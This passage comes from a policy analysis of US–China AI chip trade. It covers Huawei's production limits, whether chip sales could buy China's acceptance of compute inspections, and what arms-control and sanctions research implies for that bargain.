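| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 2026 | 1 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million |
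| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million |

The highest estimate for 2025 is four times the lowest, probably partly because much of what Huawei sold in those years was not really Chinese output. Huawei had stockpiled about 2.9 million *dies* (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), which TSMC had made for it in Taiwan despite the export controls. Each Ascend 910C chip uses two dies, so the stock was enough for about 1.4 million chips if Huawei could get enough memory. Analysts who think memory was scarce estimate fewer finished chips than those who think Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled plenty.

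These figures also leave out other Chinese chip designers. The largest of them, Cambricon, is targeting 500,000 chips for 2026, but it needs the same factories and the same kind of memory as Huawei (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*).

The estimates agree more closely on chip quality. Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the 950's processing power at the low precision companies often use to run models. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by their power and estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year, and at most 6 percent on its most generous assumptions. In McGuire's high case, Huawei produces about 4 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

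Two bottlenecks limit Huawei's chip production. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it packs about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until at least 2030. The tighter limit at present is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) named HBM as the bottleneck in September 2025, and it still was in late November 2026. Chinese memory makers were having a record year but none was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), and Huawei had not said who supplied the HBM in its products.

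Epoch AI's breakdown of this year's 1.5 million chips shows how much the shortage matters. Half use slower memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 use Korean HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025, and 80,000 use HBM smuggled more recently. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and Downing's report suggests even that figure may be too high.

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026 Nvidia can get about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and it gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a combined advantage of about 200 to 1. By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in memory supply should shrink to 11 times as Chinese factories expand, but its advantage in computing per gigabyte should grow to nine times, for a combined advantage of about 100 to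 1. Even if China smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its entire domestic supply, Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

The 600,000 H200s that Beijing has left in storage in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the processing power of all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. An H200 is roughly as powerful as an H100, and Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output for the year at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s. Beijing must care a great deal about its domestic industry or its independence to leave so much hardware idle during a shortage, or it must have badly misjudged its needs.

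### Why a training shortage reopened the door

Chinese chips passed 50 percent of the home market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware). China could still be short of training chips despite these gains, because the chips Huawei can make in quantity are better suited to running models than to training them.

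A company can spread inference over many weaker chips, since each customer's question is a separate small job. Some inference also depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it calculates. If the better version of the Ascend 950 sells for about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but less than a third as much calculation per dollar. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks and constantly exchanging results, so slow links or faulty software can leave them all idle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

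Huawei's production schedule made the shortage worse in the middle of 2026. The version of the Ascend 950 it made in the first half of the year has slower memory and is designed for one stage of inference. The version with HBM was not due until the last quarter. That left the older 910C, which uses HBM from a shrinking stockpile. DeepSeek's researchers estimate that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100.

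Analysts quoted by Feng described the July opening as a "middle-ground solution" that would temporarily ease the training bottleneck while Chinese chipmakers improved their products. This explains why the government let companies have American chips for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, but reserved inference for Huawei and its Chinese competitors. It also limited the number of imports so they would not take much business from Chinese chipmakers.

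This is the best evidence in the episode for the leverage view. The shortage made China more willing to buy, even though American conditions had not obviously improved since January. But China bought only enough to cover the gap and could have declined, and the conditions of sale included nothing it feared more than the shortage. If they had included inspectors, the shortage would have had to be worse, or the chips better, for China to buy.

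### Whether the leverage fades

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the British research institute Chatham House, argues that chips are losing their value as a point of control for three reasons. Smuggling through countries such as Malaysia is widespread and growing. Developers can get more out of the same hardware with better algorithms, as DeepSeek has done. And the economic benefits of AI depend increasingly on how widely people use it, which may not require the largest models. The commentary is mainly about whether controls can slow China down, but it also implies that China will concede less to get the chips if it can do well without them.

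Chatham House and McGuire disagree about how much hardware matters. Chatham House does not claim that Chinese chips have caught up, so it can accept nearly everything that McGuire and Epoch AI say about Huawei. McGuire replies, in effect, that hardware matters more each year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and DeepSeek, the usual example of achieving more with less compute, has named access to compute as its biggest constraint.

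McGuire is more persuasive about training. Better algorithms also help American developers, who can use them on far more chips. The price of an H200 server tripled in a year, which would not have happened if smuggling supplied what Chinese companies needed. Chatham House is more persuasive about everyday uses of AI, where a model somewhat behind the best is often good enough and can run on Chinese chips.

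US leverage shrinks when China's own supply grows faster than its needs. Suppose Chinese developers need 100 units of compute and Chinese factories provide 20, so imports could be worth up to 80 units. If the factories double their output and needs stay the same, imports are worth at most 60, and the United States can ask for less in return. If needs quadruple while output doubles, the shortfall grows to 360, and filling it becomes more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips Huawei produces slightly less than doubles from 2025 to 2026. If China's needs grew roughly as fast as the largest training runs, its dependence on imports increased. Its needs may have grown more slowly, though, because Chinese companies can choose to train smaller models.

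How quickly US leverage fades also depends on which chips the United States offers. McGuire expects Huawei to have nothing better than the H200 until the end of 2027, and not in quantity until 2028. After that, an offer of H200s will give Washington much less leverage, although China may still want more chips of that class than it can make. Nvidia's newest chips are pulling further ahead of Huawei's, so on Epoch AI's forecast an offer of those would hold its value until at least 2030. Washington could therefore keep something to trade, but only if it was prepared to sell better chips over time, which advocates of a wide US lead want to avoid.

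Demand for Nvidia's chips also depends on which software engineers are used to. A Chinese engineer who has trained models only with Nvidia's software loses months by moving to Huawei's. Once a company has rewritten its code and found the worst bugs, going back to Nvidia takes work too. Each year of denial pushes more companies to switch, as did Beijing's own import restrictions in 2026. Those restrictions suggest that the government wants Chinese companies to depend less on American chips even when Washington is willing to sell.

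Tang and Tran argue that know-your-customer rules and similar conditions make buyers more afraid of espionage, which gives them a reason to rely on their own compute. Each added layer of monitoring can therefore shorten the time during which China depends on American technology and the United States can attach conditions to it. Tang and Tran were writing about customer lists and rules against remote access. A requirement to admit inspectors would give Beijing a much stronger reason to buy from Huawei, so Washington would probably have to make any offer of chips in exchange for inspections early and include chips that Huawei could not soon match.

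## What inspection would expose, and to whom

If the United States offered China chips in exchange for inspection, Chinese officials would have to consider what inspectors would learn and who else would hear of it. States face the same problem when they negotiate over weapons. An agreement to build fewer weapons could spare them all the expense of an arms race, and inspection could ease the usual fear of cheating by letting a state show that it is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse inspection because an inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating also sees things that would help a rival in a war or an arms race.

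### Enough monitoring, but not too much

In their model, an arming state could build new weapons in secret, and a monitoring state wants to prevent that. The arming state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in weapons. The monitoring state can offer concessions in return for restraint, or it can act alone by attacking, building up its own forces or imposing sanctions.

The arming state will keep an agreement if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, the condition is

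**[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k**

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect one that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the reward for compliance, which the state loses if the other side discovers the programme. The state also loses *S* if the programme succeeds, because in the model everyone learns of the new weapons at once. *G* is the gain from having the weapons, and *k* is the cost of the programme.

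Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programme has a 20 percent chance of success and costs 1, the weapons would be worth 60, and the reward is worth 20. The state expects to gain 11 by cheating (0.2 × 60 − 1), so to deter it, the chance of losing the reward must be at least 55 percent. Monitors would then have to detect about 44 percent of unfinished programmes. If satellites detect only 25 percent, an agreement needs inspectors.

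But inspectors also learn where to strike, what to build or what to embargo. Beyond some level of access, the monitoring state would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned. The arming state expects this, so it refuses that much access. In the example, if the limit is a detection rate of 50 percent, any rate from 44 to 50 percent will support an agreement, but if the limit is 40 percent, no rate will, even though both states would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

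Coe and Vaynman's model predicts an agreement without inspectors when a state can see enough from outside. Otherwise, an agreement depends on inspections that reveal little except compliance. The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing else, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the arming state could admit more inspectors until the other side was satisfied.

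The treaties between the world wars fit this well. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the naval treaties limited them without inspectors. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Limits on air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused, largely because inspectors would have seen how weak it was. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany, might then have concluded that the guarantee was worthless.

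Washington and Moscow did accept inspectors in 1987, when they banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could lose track of the mobile launchers. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed narrower access and a sensor at a missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was the banned type, without revealing how the plant's other missiles worked.

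The largest AI data centres are slow to build and visible from above, so two countries that agreed not to build any above a certain size might need only satellites to check. Checking what the chips inside are computing is harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) distinguishes technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely both the armed forces and the civilian economy use them. When the uses look alike, monitors have to look more closely, and when a technology is widely used, a closer look reveals more about the armed forces and the economy. AI chips present both problems, because their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both sectors use them widely.

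Better sensors can help or hurt arms control. Vaynman argues in her 2021 article *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that new technology favours arms control when it detects violations while revealing little else. But the same information can also end up "revealing other capabilities or targets", as she writes in the abstract of a Belfer Center seminar on this work, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*. A camera that counts servers would be useful to both governments, but less useful if it could also read the labels on the networking equipment.

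Arms control faces obstacles besides exposure. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that governments would find the political momentum for talks even before they had to balance inspection against security. The 1987 treaty suggests that the harm from exposure is partly a matter of opinion. The new American proposal was less intrusive, but Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman's theory doesn't explain when leaders will change their minds in this way. Vaynman addresses part of that question in a 2026 book, arguing that uncertainty from domestic political change can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

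The reasoning could also become circular, because any refusal can be explained by saying that inspection would have revealed too much. Coe and Vaynman guard against this by using cabinet papers and memoirs that record what officials feared at the time. Nobody has published comparable papers from Beijing on AI, so anyone applying the theory to China has to use what inspectors would see to infer what officials ought to fear.

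### What each check would show

Coe and Vaynman call secrets "colocated" when they are in the same place as what an inspector has come to check. Many secrets are colocated with AI chips.

| Check | What the inspector needs to know | What else the check could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips there are and who holds them | Serial numbers that lead back to the seller of a smuggled chip |
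| Location verification | Which country or region a chip is in | Large clusters, and chips near military sites if the method is precise enough |
| End-use check | That the named buyer has the goods | The buyer's other equipment and some of its customers |
| Data-centre inspection | The number of chips and how cables link them | The mix of Chinese and foreign hardware, the quality of Chinese networking, the building's weak points |
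| Workload monitoring | Whether the chips are training a large model | Model designs, training methods, and customers, including military ones |
| Chip-factory inspection | How many chips leave the plant | Yields, foreign machines and spare parts, stocks of memory |

A factory's *yield*, the share of its chips that work, is especially hard to keep from an inspector. Suppose a plant starts 10,000 silicon wafers a month, each with room for 60 AI chips, and declares 240,000 working chips. The other 360,000 may have failed, or some may have gone to an undeclared data centre. The inspector can't verify the count without examining the scrap, and so learns that the yield is 40 percent, a figure the company would never publish.

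Memory stocks are equally sensitive. Outside analysts can only guess how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei holds, but an inspector in the warehouse could find out in a few days. If American officials learned when the stock would run out, they would know which supply route to close and when closing it would do the most damage.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be easier at civilian sites with no role in defence or internal security. That would make an ordinary Alibaba data centre easier to inspect than an army laboratory, unless the army rented computing power from Alibaba. An agreement could exempt military sites, but China could then put undeclared chips there, and American officials would have to decide how many they could tolerate.

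The US Commerce Department would be interested in yields and smuggling routes, intelligence agencies in military customers and building plans, and American AI companies in training methods. Some Chinese companies might also worry about what Beijing would learn. A chipmaker that had exaggerated its yields to win subsidies would have the same reason to oppose inspectors as the Soviet generals had, and might tell the government that inspections threatened national security. This is speculation, but it's a reason not to assume that exposure would do the same harm to Huawei as to the Chinese state.

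### Hidden weakness and hidden strength

Inspectors might find that China is weaker than it looks, with poor chip yields and little memory in reserve. Americans who favour maximum pressure would see this as evidence that one more push could open a decisive lead. The finding would also weaken China's position in any later bargaining, since Washington would know how badly China needed chips. The Soviet Union faced this problem in 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, a plan to let each country fly over the other's territory. An article in War on the Rocks describes the plan as an intelligence windfall for Washington at a time when Soviet security depended on hiding relative weakness.

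Inspectors might instead find that China is stronger than it looks. A factory might have learned to make high-bandwidth memory at scale, or to keep foreign lithography machines running without the manufacturer's engineers. American officials could then restrict whichever part or chemical made this possible. Coe and Vaynman cite earlier theorists who showed that a state may conceal its strength, even at the risk of war, because revealing it would help an opponent prepare.

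In their model, inspection can only reveal information that hurts the inspected state, because they assume the state would already have published anything that helped it. That assumption is a little too strong for AI. If American officials were racing because they overestimated Chinese progress, an inspector's report might calm them, whereas they would dismiss the same claim from China. But China would have to trust Washington to respond to Chinese weakness by slowing down, and the chip controls give it little reason to do so.

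### What denial adds

Coe and Vaynman include sanctions among the actions a monitoring state can take on its own. Chip denial is one such action, and the United States already has the officials, legal powers and lists of restricted companies to carry it out. Those officials could use an inspector's findings in the next export rule, so in Coe and Vaynman's model, denial lowers the level of access at which China would start to feel unsafe.

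Denial can also increase the monitoring that an agreement needs. Even honest sales records omit smuggled chips and chips made in China, and smuggling profits pay for better deception. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers in place of the missing equipment, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). One defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to look for tampering, which requires more time with the machines.

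In the earlier example, an agreement needed a detection rate between 44 and 50 percent. If denying China chips raised the minimum to 47 and lowered the maximum to 46, it would rule out any agreement, even though neither change looks large.

Denial may also help verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that export controls concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part in monitoring. Stricter enforcement would also leave China with less to hide, since smuggled chips wear out or become obsolete and nobody would replace them. China therefore has the most smuggling to hide when controls are strict on paper but poorly enforced, as they have been in 2025 and 2026. Stricter enforcement would not similarly reduce what China risks by letting inspectors into its chip factories. The fewer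 foreign chips China can get, the more it depends on its own plants, and the more useful their secrets are to anyone who wants to restrict them.

### The quarrel over location checks

Location verification appears to expose very little. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods of checking exported chips that could be in use within about a year. They judge timing a chip's replies to be highly effective and "not invasive", and rate only on-site inspection as fully invasive. Yet the Chinese government publicly challenged Nvidia over location tracking.

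On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that it could sell the H20 to China again, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways for outsiders to get in) in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone reach or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer wrote that they had no kill switches and should not have any.

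The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress had introduced that May. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to any foreign country. Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose among several mechanisms, including location checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that a company expecting a periodic audit could move the evidence beforehand, and wants random or short-notice visits. Such visits would catch more cheating, but they would also give a Chinese host less time to hide things the inspector doesn't need to see.

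In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group to which Nvidia belongs, raised its own objection, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

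By early December 2026 the act was close to passing. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bill would also include a ban of at least 18 months on sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet voted on the package. If it passes in this form, Chinese officials will see location tracking in the same law as a new ban on the best chips.

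Nvidia itself said on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The software lets customers prove which chips they have and where, and these records feed into Commerce Department audits. It already covers more than 100,000 processors. Converge Digest, a technology news site, notes that the software can read data from a machine but can't change its settings, and that Nvidia has published the code so that others can inspect it. These limits make it very different from a kill switch, but they will hardly reassure a Chinese official who doubted the 2025 denial.

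Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too imprecise to reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia. It would show that a chip was somewhere near Beijing but not whether it was in a university or an army building, which is an advantage for China. The software also monitors each chip's condition, according to Wccftech, a hardware news site. How much China would expose therefore depends on which of these records leave the country.

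*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a Chinese analysis from Fudan University, examines what buyers would have had to disclose under a draft US rule on worldwide chip sales, which the Commerce Department withdrew in March. Buyers of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had to describe their customers, their business model and even the design of their AI models. The analysis calls this "a largely one-way transparency requirement". It adds that the department might claim the right to send officials into foreign data centres to read operating logs, in which case Washington would be treating buildings on other countries' soil as an American "enclave".

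The Fudan scholars wrote mainly about Europe, Southeast Asia and the Gulf, and did not discuss what China would accept. Letting Chinese inspectors visit sites in the United States would greatly weaken their complaint about one-sidedness, but not their complaint about commercial secrets, since companies would still have to show their customers' records to foreigners.

Under China's Data Security Law of 2021, organisations in China also need official approval before giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal data. A Chinese cloud company that sent its operating logs to American export-control investigators without approval would risk breaking the law. The Chinese government could still approve such transfers under an agreement between governments, so these laws mostly prevent Washington from getting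 the information through a private deal with a Chinese buyer.

The Nvidia summons is weaker evidence of Chinese fears than it first appears. Beijing was about to block H20 sales anyway, most likely to protect Chinese chipmakers, and a security scare would have been a convenient reason. A year later it let ByteDance and Tencent import H200s under licence terms that involve reports on remote users, so it tolerates some flow of data to Washington. But location verification exists in its present form because the United States wants to stop chips from reaching China. Avellar and Grunewald hope that export enforcement will test methods that could later be used to monitor an international agreement. It may well improve the technology, but it also means that Chinese officials first encountered compute verification as a way to deny China chips.

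### Ways to reveal less

One remedy, suggested by Coe and Vaynman, is to give full access to a third party that would report only whether a state was complying. A neutral inspectorate could see the serial numbers of smuggled chips without passing them to the Commerce Department. It could also attach its own numbered seals to the chips and record only those numbers, so that its files would show how many chips there were but contain nothing that could be traced to the seller. Nuclear inspectors have used tags and seals for decades, so little of this technology is new. But no such body exists for AI, and China would have to believe that American intelligence could not infiltrate it, as it reportedly infiltrated UN inspection teams in Iraq.

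Inspectors can also check a random sample of chips without seeing the rest. If 5 percent of the chips on a declaration were fakes, a random sample of 59 would include at least one fake with a probability of about 95 percent, whether the building held 5,000 chips or 50,000. Avellar and Grunewald describe a less intrusive version, in which an inspector picks a chip at random and asks the owner to send it back at short notice. They rate this as highly effective, although nobody uses it yet for export control. Sampling works well for finding fakes among declared chips, but it can't find chips that were never declared.

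Inspectors could limit what chips can do instead of monitoring their computations. In a design that Scher and Thiergart find promising, a group of perhaps 128 chips would have fast links to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. This connection could carry answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when thousands of them train a model together. An inspector would check the cables and equipment without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think the design would need only minor changes to existing technology. China would have to let inspectors into the building, but it could keep its models and customers secret.

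The closest counterpart to the sensor at the missile plant is a device that gives a yes-or-no answer. Some Nvidia chips can already run a program in a protected area that hides the program's data from the machine's owner. Two governments could agree on a program that tests a Chinese model and reports only whether it passed. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. China would also have to trust protection designed by an American company, and Huawei's chips would need an equivalent that the United States trusted.

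A more ambitious design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a sealed case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could compare what is in the chip's memory with the declared work and report only whether they match. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They said most of the methods they examined would need years of research. Avellar and Grunewald's list of methods that could be ready within about a year does not include such a device. Re-running part of a training run to check a developer's records is also some way off, because it needs a data centre that both governments trust with the model, and none exists.

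Human inspectors, cameras and seals are available now, but most of the devices that would reveal the least are still being researched. Scher and Thiergart note that governments can often make up for missing technology by allowing more physical access. China would then have to accept the most exposure at the start, when it had the least evidence of how Washington would use what it learned.

Even a perfect device would reveal what it was built to measure. A count of China's AI chips would itself be valuable to American export officials. It might be better for the device to report only whether China is below an agreed limit, since a yes would conceal how far below it was. But the report would cover only the chips the device could detect, and American officials would still want someone to check what was leaving the factories.

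## When sanctioned states concede, and whether they believe relief will follow

Most governments under economic sanctions do not concede. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues rated sanctions at least partly successful in 34 percent of 204 cases from 1914 to 2000. Another researcher reviewed an earlier version of their list of cases and put the success rate at about 4 percent.

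### Counting successes

Hufbauer and colleagues scored each case from one to four on how far the country imposing the sanctions got what it wanted, and again from one to four on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of nine or more as a success. A case in which a government got part of what it wanted, with modest help from sanctions, scored three on both measures and so counted as a success.

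Robert Pape, a political scientist then at Dartmouth College, rechecked the 1990 edition, which covered 115 cases and claimed 40 successes. His article *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) accepts five of them. Of the other 35, he found that 18 were settled by force or the threat of it, as when India conquered the state of Hyderabad in four days in 1948. In eight the target had made no meaningful concession, six were trade disputes, and the outcome of three could not be determined. One supposed success, against Greece in 1925, involved no sanctions because the League of Nations had chosen a show of naval force instead.

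Pape credits sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, the sanctions or the threat of them came first, and nothing else explains the concession better. Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped, which is a sensible question for a government that plans to use every tool it has. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, responded to Pape in the same journal, and he held to his conclusion in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Pape's stricter test is more useful for China, because the United States is very unlikely to threaten war to get inspectors into a data centre.

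A later dataset also includes threats that never led to sanctions. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes its 1,412 cases, nearly half of which are trade disputes. The success rate doubles if one leaves out cases with no known outcome and counts negotiated settlements as successes.

| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
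| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 | Sanctions helped the sender get at least part of what it wanted | 34% |
| Pape | 115 | The target conceded, and sanctions explain it best | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 | The target gave in, wholly or partly | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues, known outcomes | 1,024 | The target gave in, wholly or partly | 37.5% |
| Morgan and colleagues, known outcomes | 1,024 | The target gave in or negotiated a settlement | 56% |

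By the broadest definition, the dataset contains 576 successes, 45 percent of which came before the sender imposed sanctions. The political scientist Daniel Drezner had predicted an even larger share in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). A government that would rather concede than endure sanctions has no reason to wait for them, so the governments that are sanctioned tend to be those that have decided to bear them.

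China has been under the chip controls for more than four years, while three-quarters of the episodes in the dataset ended within 2.7 years. We can infer little from this delay about whether China would have agreed to inspections, because Washington never asked for them. In an ordinary case, a delay this long would suggest that any easy concession would have come by now.

### Why rivals concede less

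Drezner's best-known argument is that a sanctioned country is less willing to concede when it expects more disputes with the country sanctioning it. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998), he models a target that compares the harm from enduring sanctions with the harm from conceding, which includes being weaker in later disputes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sanctions do 10 units of harm and the concession does 6. The target concedes if it expects good relations afterwards. But if it expects three more disputes, and the concession would do another 2 units of harm in each, the harm from conceding rises to 12 and it holds out.

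A concession can weaken a country by giving its opponent something useful or by showing the opponent that pressure works. Governments are most willing to sanction their adversaries, but adversaries concede least. In 1992 Israel, an American ally, agreed to freeze new settlements in return for $10 billion in loan guarantees that the Bush administration had withheld. Iraq had refused to leave Kuwait under far heavier sanctions, which cost it about half its national income.

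In Drezner's model, even adversaries may make moderate concessions if sanctions hurt the target much more than the sender. Denying China advanced chips may well meet that condition. But inspection is close to the worst concession to ask of a rival, because it gives the sender information it can use later. If China instead promised to stop its developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models, it would give up something of value, but American officials would learn nothing they could use in the next export rule.

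The figures in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* fit this argument. Sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of cases where the two countries had been on cordial terms, 33 percent where relations were neutral, and 19 percent where they were hostile. Seven of the nine successes between hostile countries involved military force or the threat of it. The other two, out of roughly 47 hostile cases, amount to about the success rate that Pape found overall, so the optimists and the pessimists hardly disagree about sanctions between enemies.

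Friends may also concede more because they trade more with each other and so have more to lose. Hufbauer and colleagues tried to allow for trade and other differences, and found only modest support for an independent effect of good relations. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* argues more confidently that expectations of future conflict best explain why American economic pressure has generally failed against countries including China.

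### States that never start

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth, thinks sanctions are more effective than the record of imposed sanctions suggests. From the 1970s, Congress passed laws requiring penalties for countries that broke the rules against spreading nuclear weapons. According to *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the threat of these penalties deterred governments that depended on the United States for trade, aid or protection from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The governments that went ahead, and that Washington then had to sanction, were isolated and had little to lose. Imposed sanctions would therefore have a low success rate even if the policy as a whole worked well.

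Miller tested the argument using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the decades after. American pressure also stopped some existing programmes, such as Taiwan's. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, says this can happen if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions.

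Saunders, Coe and colleagues broadly accepted this in a 2019 roundtable on Miller's later book on the subject, but two of their objections matter for chips. Julia Macdonald pointed out that the main nuclear exporters began restricting sales in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from American threats. Andrew Coe, who also helped develop the theory that states refuse inspection because it reveals too much, doubted Miller's claim that rewards work less well than sanctions. Sanctions lower the value of building a bomb and rewards raise the value of not building one, so he would expect both to work under similar conditions. If Coe is right, the countries hurt most by chip denial should also be the most tempted by an offer of chips.

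Malaysia and the Gulf states resemble Miller's dependent countries more than China does. China has no American troops or military aid to lose, and it had a large AI industry before the controls began. Malaysia and the Gulf states want American chips, have no domestic supplier like Huawei, and might accept checks to keep buying. If they do so quietly, chip policy will have produced some compute verification without a dispute that researchers could count.

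Miller's argument also suggests that the United States had its best chance of winning inspections before October 2022, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips and China had most to lose. Washington could have made inspections a condition of continued sales. Once it had cut China off, it could threaten to withhold only what remained, such as H200 licences and rented compute below the new threshold. This is a criticism only if inspections were the aim, since officials who wanted to slow China down had no reason to wait.

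### Large demands and other suppliers

Sanctions succeed more often when the demand is small. In the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, sanctions with modest aims, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded 51 percent of the time. Sanctions meant to change a regime, weaken a military or force some other major change of policy succeeded about 30 percent of the time, and those meant to stop minor military adventures succeeded 21 percent of the time.

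It isn't obvious whether inspection would be a modest or a major policy change. The 1990 edition gave nuclear nonproliferation as an example of a modest change, though the governments concerned might have disagreed. Location verification on imported H200s could reasonably count as modest. Regular foreign visits to the plants that make Huawei's chips would be a major change in how China treats its most protected industry.

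Targets also endure sanctions better if they can get the goods elsewhere or make something similar. Pape regards substitution as one of the main reasons sanctions fail, along with nationalism and rulers' ability to shift the harm onto people they don't care about. In 1996 the United States passed a law against foreign investment in Iranian oil and gas, then waived it for European companies, so Iran kept its access to Western oilfield technology. Sanctions succeed more often when several countries impose them. Morgan and colleagues put the success rate, by the strictest definition, at 51 percent for multilateral sanctions and 31 percent for those imposed by one country.

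The chip controls do well on both counts, because the Netherlands and Japan take part and China cannot replace ASML as a supplier. But weaker domestic chips, smuggled chips and rented chips have been enough to keep China's developers within months of the American leaders.

Successful sanctions also cost the target more, an average of 3.3 percent of its national income compared with 1.6 percent for failed ones. The two million H200s that Chinese companies ordered would have cost about $54 billion, or less than 0.3 percent of an economy of roughly $20 trillion. But China's loss from not having the chips could be many times their price if advanced AI changes the whole economy, or less than their price if ordinary uses run well enough on Chinese hardware.

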